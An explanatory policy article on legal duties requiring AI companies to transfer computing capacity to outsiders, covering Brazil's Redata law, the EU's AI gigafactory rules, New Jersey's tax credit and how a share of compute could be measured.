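# Requiring AI Companies to Transfer Computing Capacity to Others

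## What a compute-transfer obligation is

A compute-transfer obligation is a legal duty on an AI company or data-centre operator to make part of its computing capacity available to someone outside the company. The recipient might be a university, a competitor, a government agency or the general public, and might pay the market price, a regulated price or nothing. Most of the rules that come close to this today are conditions on public support, under which a company accepts a tax break or a grant and provides some of its capacity in return. Outright compulsion, which a company can't avoid by turning down support, is easy to confuse with these conditions because both can specify the same percentage of capacity.

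Compute-transfer obligations are a form of compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why hardware attracts policymakers. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them, but a chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time. A company that has to share a chip therefore loses the use of it for as long as the sharing lasts.

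### Compute, training and running a model

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from accelerators, chips designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing images; Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia's H100, its 2022 flagship, cost $34,000 at release.

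Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. In training, chips process large amounts of text or other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Running the trained model to answer questions is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model answers a great many questions, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI compute. The split varies by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts both experiments and training runs as research, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

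Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the job among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes its own batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then pool their results, and all start the next step with the same updated weights. No chip can move on until the pooling is finished, and training may take hundreds of thousands of steps.

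Slow connections between chips can add months to the training of a model. In a hypothetical example, a model has 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and each chip has to send 20 gigabytes at every step. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second moves this in 1.6 seconds, while an office internet connection of one gigabit a second takes 160 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the fast link adds about two days of waiting and the slow one about six months. Engineers can shrink this traffic and overlap it with the arithmetic, which reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. Larger models need even more communication, because their weights don't fit in a single chip's memory and the chips must also exchange partial results within each step.

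That is why companies pack accelerators into one building and wire them together as a cluster, a group of chips that works as a single system. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report a cluster only if it sat in a single data centre, had internal links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of one current site, OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, and reports that it needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

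Scattered chips are still useful for many tasks. A modest model needs only one or a few accelerators to answer a question, as do most small experiments. So 5,000 accelerators spread over fifty towns could serve many users or run experiments for several thousand students, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model. A transfer law that specifies the number of chips but not how they are connected would let the company choose whether to provide scattered chips or a connected cluster.

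### Who holds compute

Ownership is the most direct measure, and it is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

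Most organisations rent accelerators through the cloud, using a provider's machines over the internet, instead of owning them. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of cloud infrastructure revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, in a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The three companies' combined share has barely changed from the 62% that Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives for about a year earlier, though Amazon's share has fallen and Google's has risen. These percentages are a loose guide to shares of AI computing because they measure revenue, only about a third of which comes from AI-specific services.

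Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters was located in the United States and 15% in China. It also found that the share held by governments and universities was shrinking. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates are similar despite using different methods, which is some reason to trust them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5%. An EU law that covered only data centres in the EU could therefore draw on less than 5% of the world's advanced compute, whatever percentage it required companies to transfer.

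Investment in computing capacity is growing quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year.

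### Five elements

Five questions are enough to describe any obligation of this kind:

1. Who owes the capacity?
2. What percentage must they give up, and of what total?
3. What do they hand over?
4. Who receives it?
5. What does the recipient pay?

Deciding who owes compute is difficult because the company that owns an accelerator is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. A duty on owners would therefore barely apply to either developer. A duty on users would cover both, but they would have to sublet rented machines, which their contracts may forbid. If the law named both owners and users, a rented chip would count twice.

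The base is the total to which the percentage applies, and a lot of money can depend on how it is defined. Google's base could be every accelerator it owns, or only those used by its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the matching number of Nvidia H100s. The range is wide largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its machines between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A regulator who chose the narrower base would have to rely on the company's own records.

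The amount of compute a company must transfer also depends on the date used to calculate it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. A 5 percent obligation would have been about 19,000 H100-equivalents in January and 87,000 in December.

As for what changes hands, there are at least four possibilities:

- Chips. The recipient takes the hardware away, and then has to find a building, a network, technicians and a supply of electricity for it.
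- Machine time. The company goes on running the data centre, and the recipient gets the use of certain accelerators for certain hours. An hour that nobody uses is lost, because nobody can store it for later.
- Cloud credits. These are vouchers that the recipient spends with a cloud provider. They usually have a value in money, so they buy less compute when prices rise.
- Model use. The recipient sends questions to the company's finished model. This is the narrowest form, since it pays for inference on a model that the company chose and gives no capacity for training another one.

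Sastry and colleagues compare cloud credits with public facilities. Credits are quicker to set up, because they need no new institution and use existing providers' expertise, but they can also strengthen the largest cloud companies. Machine time raises the same concern, because a recipient who builds everything around Amazon's tools on free Amazon machines will probably become an Amazon customer afterwards.

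The recipient must be outside the company and have some entitlement to the capacity. A subsidiary does not count, because otherwise Google could meet its duty by assigning chips to DeepMind. A law might name the recipients, have a public body allocate the capacity, or let the company choose. If a company had a duty to help "researchers" and could choose which ones, it would have good reason to favour those who cause it no trouble.

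The price paid for the transferred capacity can range from zero to the full market rate. Even a duty to sell at the market rate can be a burden, because a company short of accelerators for its own models may value an hour of machine time at more than that rate. The payment then doesn't cover its full opportunity cost, which is what it could have earned by keeping the capacity.

### One company under five rules

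Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators in a single cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Abilene site was running about that many Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, on more than 200 megawatts. Now suppose a law covers 5,000 of the company's accelerators, or 5%, for one year. The table lists five things the law might require. It omits the element that the company owes something, because that is true in every case.

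| What the company must do with the 5,000 | Base and percentage | What it hands over | Outside recipient | Price | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a public research body free use of them | 5% of chips owned | Machine time | Yes | Zero | Compute-transfer obligation |
| Sell time on them to outside customers | 5% of chips owned | Machine time | Yes | Market rate | Compute-transfer obligation |
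| Pay their rental value to the treasury | 5% of chips owned, as a way to work out the sum | Money | Yes, but of money | None to set | Tax |
| Use them for its own safety research | 5% of chips owned | Nothing | No | None | Internal spending rule |
| Switch them off | 5% of chips owned | Nothing | No | None | Cap |

The simplest example is giving away the use of all 5,000 accelerators for a year, which transfers 43.8 million accelerator-hours (5,000 × 8,760 hours). The cost depends on rental prices, but it can be estimated to an order of magnitude. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 5,000 accelerators account for about 10 megawatts, which would bring in roughly $20 million a month, or $240 million over the year.

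The forced sale also has all five elements, even though it involves no subsidy. The company loses the right to decide who uses its machines. The harm depends on how it was using them before. A cloud provider that already rents out half its fleet could comply without changing anything. For a laboratory that needs every chip for its own models, giving up the same 5% would be a real loss, and the capacity might go to a direct competitor.

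With the cash payment, the company also calculates 5% of its compute, but it pays the government what that share would cost to rent and keeps using all 100,000 accelerators. This is a tax calculated from the company's compute. The treasury could use the money to rent accelerators for researchers, who might notice little difference if plenty were available. But Epoch AI notes that the leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. In a market like that, a right to use 5,000 accelerators may not be worth the same as the money to rent them.

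The safety-research rule changes what the machines do, and people who worry about dangerous AI might like it for that reason, but nobody outside the company gains any capacity. The company picks the questions, employs the researchers and sees the results first. If the law instead gave an independent institute the right to run its own experiments on the same 5,000 accelerators, the rule would become a transfer obligation, even though the chips would stay where they are and the research might be on the same subject.

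After a gift or sale of 5,000 accelerators, all 100,000 are still working, and only the user of those 5,000 has changed. Switching them off instead would leave 95,000 working. Somebody who wants AI development to go more slowly would therefore prefer the cap, and might object to the transfer because it could bring in another developer.

All five rules in the table have an obligated company and a base. The two transfers differ from the other three because computing capacity leaves the company's control and an outsider has a claim to it. The price can be anything from zero to the market rate without changing the category.

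Real laws could mix these. A statute might let the company either provide machine time or pay its rental value, and whether it transferred any compute would then depend on which option was cheaper that year.

### Donation, condition and compulsion

The five elements describe what the company transfers and to whom, but not why it agreed to do so, and much of the politics concerns that reason. A simple test is to ask what happens if the company refuses.

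A company that transfers computing capacity without being obliged to is making a donation. Technology companies have donated cloud credits to universities, for example. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) acknowledges that credits and partnerships give researchers access to tools they could not otherwise afford. It also warns that dependence on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit their platforms and make results harder to reproduce. The donor decides how much to give and to whom, and can stop giving.

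A transfer is a condition if a company that refuses loses a benefit but can otherwise carry on. The benefit may be a tax exemption, a grant, cheap land or a quicker permit. The rules in Brazil, New Jersey and the European Union that most resemble a transfer obligation are all of this type. A company can compare the value of the benefit with the cost of the transfer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States. Giving away 5% of that data centre would cost nearly $10 million a month at opening rents. On those figures, the transfer would cost more than the tax benefit after about three years (somewhat longer if rents fall), so a company should accept a two-year commitment but turn down a ten-year one.

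Speed may give governments more bargaining power than tax. In the same model, a year's delay costs the data centre roughly $550 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster review to projects that meet public goals such as clean energy or investment in the grid. Governments could also offer it in return for a share of capacity, though that passage does not propose this.

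A transfer is compulsory if the company is penalized for refusing and cannot escape the duty by giving up a benefit. The distinction between a compulsory transfer and a conditional one can be unclear. A firm that turns down a subsidy can still build with its own money, but a firm that rejects the terms of an operating permit cannot open at all. Judged by the pressure on the company, those permit terms are closer to compulsion, even if they are formally a condition. How courts treat such cases is a separate question.

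As of 5 December 2026, no known law compels an AI company or data-centre operator to hand over computing capacity for nothing in return, though no country-by-country survey has confirmed this. Some proposals would impose similar duties. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants the US Congress to make large cloud providers serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms, as American law has required of railways and telephone companies. This duty would be compulsory and would specify the companies that owe it, the service, the customers and, loosely, the price. It would not set a percentage of capacity to provide or a base for calculating one, so a provider with no spare capacity could turn a new customer away as long as it turned everyone else away on the same terms.

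## Laws that exchange public support for a share of capacity

Since September 2026, a company that builds or expands a data centre in Brazil can avoid several federal taxes on its equipment if it makes 10% of the service available to the Brazilian market. The European Union wants a larger share of the capacity of its planned AI "gigafactories", typically about a third, but it pays a matching share of the cost of the machines. New Jersey offered AI companies a tax credit. All three offers are optional for companies.

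### How Redata became law

The Brazilian government created Redata, a special tax regime for data-centre services, with Provisional Measure 1,318 of 17 September 2025. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately but expires after a few months unless Congress approves it, and Congress never voted on this one. Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026), a Brazilian Senate news report, attributes this to a lack of support. The measure expired on 25 February 2026, according to a statement by trade associations that Abinee (2026) circulated to the electronics industry. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 11.196, de 21 de novembro de 2005* (2005), the lower house's consolidated copy of the tax law that the measure amended, gives 1 January 2026 as the start of the tax relief, which therefore lasted eight weeks.

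A replacement bill reached the Senate on the day the measure expired. It stayed there for six months, during which senators filed 39 amendments, according to the official timeline in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026). The Senate passed the bill on 1 September, and President Lula signed it as Law 15,504 on 15 September. TNOnline's *Lula sanciona projeto de lei do Redata* reports that he vetoed nothing, so the law is the same as the final bill, whose main conditions the law firm BMA reproduced in *Redata* (2026).

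The benefit is a suspension of four federal taxes on computing equipment: import duty, a tax on industrial products and two versions of a social contribution, one for domestic purchases and one for imports. The suspension later becomes a permanent exemption if the company keeps its other promises. The government expects to give up R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years.

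### Ten per cent of what?

The duty falls on the company that installs or expands the data centre, whether it offers cloud services, trains AI models or runs them. A developer that only rents machines there does not have this duty. The company calculates its 10% only from the capacity it installs with the tax benefits, so a cloud provider with ten older data centres in Brazil and one new one under Redata would count only the new one.

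The 2025 measure required 10% of the *capacity* for processing, storing and handling data. Congress changed the wording in the 2026 law, which requires 10% of the *effective supply* (*fornecimento efetivo*) of the same services. Suppose a data centre could deliver 100 million accelerator-hours a year, but its customers use only 60 million. The 2025 measure would require 10 million hours. If effective supply means what the company actually delivers, the 2026 law would require 6 million. On that reading, a company with unused machines has to provide less, and accelerators don't have to stand idle to satisfy a quota.

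Neither version specifies a unit for measuring capacity. Both combine processing, storage and data handling into one total, although there is no obvious way to add a terabyte of storage to an accelerator-hour. If regulators accepted a combined total, a company could offer Brazilian customers mostly storage and keep its accelerators for other customers.

The 2025 measure avoided the problem by counting money. For capacity that the company sold, the share was

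domestic share = yearly revenue from Brazilian customers ÷ total yearly revenue,

with both figures limited to services from the subsidised equipment. This is easy to check against invoices, but it doesn't measure compute. A company that charged Brazilian customers twice its export price would reach 10% of revenue after selling them just over 5% of its accelerator-hours. Own use is a bigger gap. On a literal reading, a developer that kept 99% of its machines for its own models and sold the last 1% to Brazilian firms would score 100%, because all its sales revenue would be domestic.

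Whether the new regime includes the revenue test matters more than the change from "capacity" to "effective supply". Much of the detail depends on regulation. When Lula signed the law, Agência Brasil's *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters* (2026) reported that the government still had to set the technical criteria and the procedure for admitting companies.

### Selling capacity, giving it away or paying instead

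A company can meet the entire quota by selling capacity. The clause sets no maximum price, so it doesn't help a university that can't afford accelerators. It also doesn't reserve any capacity for universities, start-ups or small firms, so the buyer could be a large bank that pays the same rate as a customer abroad. The quota changes nothing for a cloud provider that already earns a third of its revenue in Brazil.

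The quota does affect a data centre built to serve foreign customers. Folha do Juruá's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* explains that the company may not export its quota or use it internally, even if it argues that there is no demand in Brazil. It would have to cut its price until Brazilian customers came, or choose another way to comply. (Under the revenue test, an offer that nobody accepted would have counted for nothing.)

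| Way to comply | Who gains | Amount | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in Brazil | Any domestic customer | 10% of effective supply | Little or nothing if it would have sold there anyway |
| Direct capacity to research institutes or public authorities | Researchers, government and start-ups that public programmes support | 10%; the 2025 measure counted free capacity at a higher rate | The rental value, if the capacity is free |
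| Invest in research and development | Research institutes, universities, technology funds and similar bodies | 10% of the value of the equipment bought with tax relief | Money, on top of a 2% research investment that every participant owes |

The only option that resembles a gift of compute is providing free capacity to researchers or the state, and companies do not have to choose it. The 2025 measure tried to make this option more attractive with a multiplier, whose value was left to regulation. With a multiplier of four, a company that gave away 2.5% of its capacity would have met the full 10% requirement. The company also had to prove the gift each year with a report from an independent, government-accredited auditor.

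I doubt that any realistic multiplier would persuade a company with plenty of Brazilian customers.

Selling to them costs it nothing extra, but it loses rent on even a small gift. The multiplier would mainly help an exporter that struggled to find buyers at home.

A company that imports R$1 billion of equipment under Redata must invest R$20 million in Brazilian research, and can invest a further R$100 million to avoid the quota. That is a high price for most sellers. If the data centre earned R$500 million a year and had to offer Brazilian customers a 20% discount to sell them a tenth of its output, the discount would cost about R$10 million a year. The discounts would take ten years to add up to R$100 million, and the accelerators would probably be obsolete by then. Paying to avoid the quota makes more sense for a developer that wants every chip for its own models, in which case Brazil receives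 research funding but no compute.

In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the quota is 8% instead of 10%, and the compulsory research investment is 1.6% instead of 2%. The lower rates are meant to spread data centres around the country. Brazil has at least 160, of which 110 are in the Southeast. But in the text that BMA reproduces, the reduction doesn't apply to the buy-out, which stays at 10% of the value of the equipment. Local users also get no priority, so a data centre in the Northeast can sell its entire 8% to customers in São Paulo.

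### What happens to a company that ignores the quota

Redata penalises companies much less for missing their capacity commitment than for missing its environmental and research requirements. Participants must run entirely on renewable or low-emission electricity, use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, meet sustainability standards and make the 2% research investment. A company that fails to meet any of these requirements must pay the suspended taxes, with interest and a late-payment fine.

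According to Folha do Juruá, a company that misses the capacity quota loses the tax benefits on new equipment, and the government cancels its registration if it hasn't corrected the problem 180 days after the official notice. The company doesn't have to repay anything, but the 2025 measure also barred it and its corporate group from rejoining for two years.

The penalty is therefore only as large as the tax relief the company still hopes to receive, which may soon be small. The 2025 measure gave relief for five years in principle, but ended it on 31 December 2026 for every tax except import duty, because Brazil is replacing its consumption taxes. *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, by the law firm Machado Meyer, reports that the bill kept the same deadlines and that the best combination of benefits is available in 2026. The government's forecast, which drops from R$5.2 billion to R$1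 billion, is consistent with this. A company with no plans to expand could buy all its equipment before the end of 2026, take the full relief and neglect the quota in 2027, and it would lose almost nothing.

### New Jersey's tax credit

New Jersey created its credit, the Next New Jersey programme for AI, in 2024. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in accelerator rental, obtained $250 million through it. That sum would pay for roughly 5,000 accelerators for a year at the rents assumed earlier for a new American data centre, which is a reasonable benchmark for anything the company offers in return.

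The programme linked support for AI companies to benefits for universities and start-ups, but such benefits need not include compute. A company can work with a university through internships, lectures or joint research without giving it any machine time. To secure capacity, a state would have to specify an amount in the agreement. It would also need that figure to show that the company had fallen short.

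In 2026 the state repealed the credits it had not yet committed. This saved money but left the state with no credits to offer later applicants in exchange for capacity. The same would happen in Brazil if Congress ended Redata. If the duty to provide capacity did not depend on a subsidy, it would remain in force after the subsidy ended.

### Europe buys its share

The EU's version is closer to an investment. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) added Article 12b to the law governing the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments jointly fund supercomputers. The article sets the terms for AI gigafactories, facilities big enough to develop very large models and run them for many users. The Council expects the next generation of leading models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors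 as the EU's most powerful AI centres now have.

Article 12b places the obligation on a consortium that applies for and wins public funding. The organisation that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. Amazon or Microsoft therefore couldn't lead one, although the rules allow for foreign partners and suppliers that meet security conditions. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have no obligation under Article 12b unless they join a consortium.

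The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital expenditure on a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium pays for the rest. Access time is then directly proportional to what each side paid. Take a gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators and €4 billion of computing infrastructure, where the EU pays the maximum and the countries match it exactly:

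| Contributor | Payment | Share of access time | Accelerator-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% | 149 million |
| Participating countries | €680 million | 17% | 149 million |
| Consortium | €2.64 billion | 66% | 578 million |
| Total | €4 billion | 100% | 876 million |

The public share is 34%, or about 298 million accelerator-hours a year, assuming every accelerator runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. With 90% availability, the figure drops to 268 million. The share could be smaller, because the EU contributes at most 17%, or larger, because countries may pay more than the EU does.

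Brazil's 10% of the same facility would be at most 88 million hours, which Brazilian customers would have to pay for. The European public bodies would control more than three times as much, but only after spending €1.36 billion.

### Does the consortium give anything up?

Two details make the deal better for the public than an even exchange of money for access time, in which the consortium would seem to transfer nothing for free.

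The consortium pays the operating costs of the whole gigafactory, including those of the public share. If the gigafactory drew 200 megawatts, roughly as much as the Abilene site, and the consortium paid an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about €175 million a year. The public's 34% would account for about €60 million of that, or around €300 million over five years, not counting staff and repairs.

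The percentages apply to the cost of computing infrastructure, but Article 12b doesn't list exactly what that includes. If a project spent €4 billion on computing infrastructure and another €1 billion on land, buildings and power supply that fell outside the definition, a 34% public contribution would be €1.36 billion. That is 27% of the project's €5 billion total, but the public would still receive 34% of the access time. A consortium would prefer a broad definition, because it would bring in more public money for the same share of time.

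The public's €1.36 billion works out to about €0.91 per accelerator-hour over five years, assuming full availability. Whether that is cheap depends on what comparable machines rent for and how quickly they lose value.

The EU can instead commit to buying access time, worth up to the same 17% of capital expenditure, without owning any hardware. The consortium would then raise more of the construction money itself, and could show lenders that it had a guaranteed customer.

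### Who can use Europe's hours, and on what terms

In Brazil the company picks its customers. In a gigafactory, the Joint Undertaking's governing board sets the conditions for the EU's share, and Article 12b names several groups who must get access for free:

- users from public bodies;
- companies doing research and innovation that certain EU programmes fund, or that has earned an EU quality label for strong proposals;
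- small and medium-sized companies and fast-growing "scale-ups", for their own innovation work.

A large company that wants to run an ordinary commercial product isn't on the list. The board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in the queue. If one type of user gets far too much or too little computing time compared with demand, the board must correct this. The EU can also give free time to teams that build open models at the frontier, and it would choose those teams through a Europe-wide competition.

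These rules cover the EU's 149 million hours in the example. The participating countries allocate their own 149 million hours, though they can donate time to the EU, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies.

In a gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators, 34 per cent of access time could mean 34,000 accelerators all year or all 100,000 for 124 days. Both provide the same number of accelerator-hours, but only the second would let a public project train a model on the entire cluster. Article 12b leaves the schedule and the method of accounting to separate agreements. It requires a gigafactory with several sites to link them with very fast connections and run them as one system, so the consortium can't satisfy the public share with a collection of isolated machines.

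The EU owns its part of the hardware for at least five years from the start of operations, and longer if the consortium substantially upgrades the machines. If ownership then passes to the consortium, the EU receives the remaining value of its part as extra access time. If the machines are worth 10% of their original price by then, the EU's part, originally €680 million, would be worth €68 million. At €1 per accelerator-hour, that would buy 68 million hours, equal to about five and a half months of the EU's former share. At €2, it would buy half as many. Article 12b gives no conversion price, so the consortium and the Joint Undertaking will have to agree on one in their contract, preferably while the machines are still fairly new.

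That contract, called a hosting agreement, must contain a service level agreement on the quality of service for public users. By 31 January each year, the operator must send the governing board an audit report and data on how much of the EU's time people used in the previous year. The consortium also needs approval from a body of EU and national representatives before it offers access to its own 66% to foreign organisations that might raise security concerns, or makes a major change to the gigafactory's ownership or purpose.

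Disputes under the hosting agreement go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where the EU could rely on its contractual right to a specified share of computing time and, if it had helped pay for construction, its ownership of part of the hardware. If a company stopped serving Brazilian customers after buying its last subsidised accelerator, Brazil's tax authorities could only deny it further tax breaks, which it would no longer need.

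## How to measure a share of compute

Large AI companies own several generations of accelerators, so 5% of a company's chips is rarely 5% of its compute. Brazil's law doesn't specify a unit for its 10%. The EU can measure its share in access time because the share comes from one known set of machines. A duty on a company's whole fleet needs a unit that works across different chips.

Suppose a company has 60,000 older chips and 40,000 newer ones. An older chip provides 1 unit of performance and draws 0.7 kilowatts, while a newer one provides 2.5 units and draws 1 kilowatt. The whole fleet provides 160,000 units and draws 82 megawatts. The law requires the company to transfer 5% of its computing capacity and lets it choose which chips to use.

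| What the law counts | Older chips needed | Share of performance | Newer chips needed | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 3.1% | 5,000 | 7.8% |
| Power | 5,857 | 3.7% | 4,100 | 6.4% |
| Performance | 8,000 | 5% | 3,200 | 5% |

Unless the law measures the share by performance, a company that wants to keep as much compute as possible will hand over older chips. If the law counts chips, the recipient gets 3.1% of the fleet's performance instead of 5%. Measuring by power raises this only slightly, because 4.1 megawatts of older chips provide 3.7% of the fleet's performance.

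The law could instead require a proportional slice of the fleet, here 3,000 older chips and 2,000 newer ones. That is exactly 5% of the chips, the power and the performance, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. But the recipient gets a mixed set of machines. In large training jobs, slow chips hold up all the others, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) points out. If every chip received the same amount of work, the newer ones would spend most of their time waiting, and the 5,000 chips would deliver 5,000 units of performance instead of 8,000. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but a recipient who wants to train one model would probably prefer 3,200 newer chips.

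### Six possible units

| Unit | What it captures | How a company could comply with inferior capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How many accelerators change hands | Provide the oldest ones |
| Accelerator-hours | How many, and for how long | Provide old chips, or scattered hours that nobody can use |
| Theoretical operations per second | The highest speed on the manufacturer's datasheet | Provide chips with fast arithmetic but little memory or slow connections |
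| Chip equivalents | Speed compared with a reference chip | Provide chips that rate well on the chosen test but badly on the recipient's work |
| Megawatts | Electricity supply | Provide inefficient chips, or count power that the machines never draw |
| Operations performed | Calculations completed | Complete them slowly, or count wasteful ones |

Chip counts go out of date within months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes accelerators with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter. Accelerator-hours have the same weakness, since an hour on a 2022 chip counts as much as an hour on a 2026 chip.

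Theoretical operations per second take speed into account, but a chip's top speed depends on the precision of its calculations. Storing each number in fewer bits makes the chip faster and the arithmetic less exact. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese statistical rules that use 32-bit speeds and a planned American futures contract whose unit is one H100 running 16-bit calculations for an hour. If a law didn't specify the precision, the company would choose the one at which its old chips compared best with its new ones.

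Chip equivalents turn these speeds into a single number. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This makes it easy to add up different chips, but in practice moving data often limits a chip more than arithmetic does. When a model processes a long document, the chip has to keep fetching data from memory, and chips that share the work have to exchange results. Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposes an index for Epoch AI that also includes memory and communication between chips.

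Measuring by the index gives very different results. On a task where a model has already stored about 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and receives 1,000 new ones, Nvidia's recent GB300 can handle eight times as much work as the older H200. Its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. If the newer chips in the example were eight times as good at inference as the older ones, the fleet would have 380,000 inference units, and the 8,000 older chips would make up 2.1% of them, compared with 5% of performance.

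Even the factor of eight is theoretical. When Epoch AI checked its model against real results for one AI system, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If the older chips had no such shortfall, the newer ones would have only four times their throughput, and the same 8,000 chips would make up 3.6% of inference capacity.

A legislature could deal with this by requiring the company to pass two tests, one for peak arithmetic and one for inference. To pass both, the company in the example would need either 19,000 older chips (at the factor of eight), which draw 13.3 megawatts, or 3,200 newer chips, which draw 3.2 megawatts. It would therefore have good reason to hand over the newer chips. Two tests would also help if the law adjusted the duty for growth, because the two measures grow at different rates. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026) finds that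 peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6× over the same period.

Older chips can still be useful for training. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese laboratories could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at about 50% extra cost if they had access to Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. A recipient might accept a larger number of older chips if someone else paid for the extra electricity and space.

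### Megawatts and completed work

AI companies often describe their size in units of power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Power is easy to meter, and a company can't hide a data centre's large electricity supply. But new chips usually do more computing per megawatt, so a company can meet a power quota by transferring older chips that do less.

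The law would also have to specify whether to measure the power of the chips alone or include the rest of the data centre. OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, has a rated power of 700 watts, or 1,180 watts with its share of everything else the data centre runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. A duty to transfer 10 megawatts would therefore cover about 14,300 of these chips by rated power, but only 8,500 by total power. Jalapeño also can't train models, so neither amount would help a university that wanted to train one.

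Design capacity is an even looser measure. Li and colleagues describe a small site in Shanghai whose ten servers had an electricity supply designed for 180 kilowatts but drew about 54.5. A company allowed to count the design figure would appear to provide more than three times as much power as its machines used.

Counting operations performed avoids these problems, because idle or broken machines contribute nothing. But it ignores how quickly the recipient can use its share. Suppose a recipient is entitled to 10^24 operations, on accelerators that each manage at most 10^15 a second and 40% of that in practice. The work takes six days with 5,000 accelerators and more than nine months with 100, though the company delivers the same number of operations in both cases. Operations performed are also a poor measure of the base, the total from which the share is calculated, because a company that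 left half its machines idle, or ran its own models more efficiently, would perform fewer operations and owe less.

None of the six units is enough on its own. The most practical unit for most transfers is probably accelerator-hours on a named type of chip, with the number of hours calculated from performance. Recipients can plan around hours on a particular chip, and the performance calculation stops the company from choosing a worse chip.

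### Five per cent of which machines?

The base can matter even more than the unit. A legislature has at least four choices to make.

**Owned or rented chips.** Because developers such as OpenAI rent most of their hardware, a law that covers both owners and users has to avoid counting the same chip twice. The law could assign each chip to whoever has the right to decide what runs on it. A chip that OpenAI rents for three years would count toward OpenAI's total, while a chip that Oracle rents out by the hour would count toward Oracle's. The law would need a minimum rental period, perhaps one year, and some companies would sign slightly shorter contracts to keep rented chips out of their totals.

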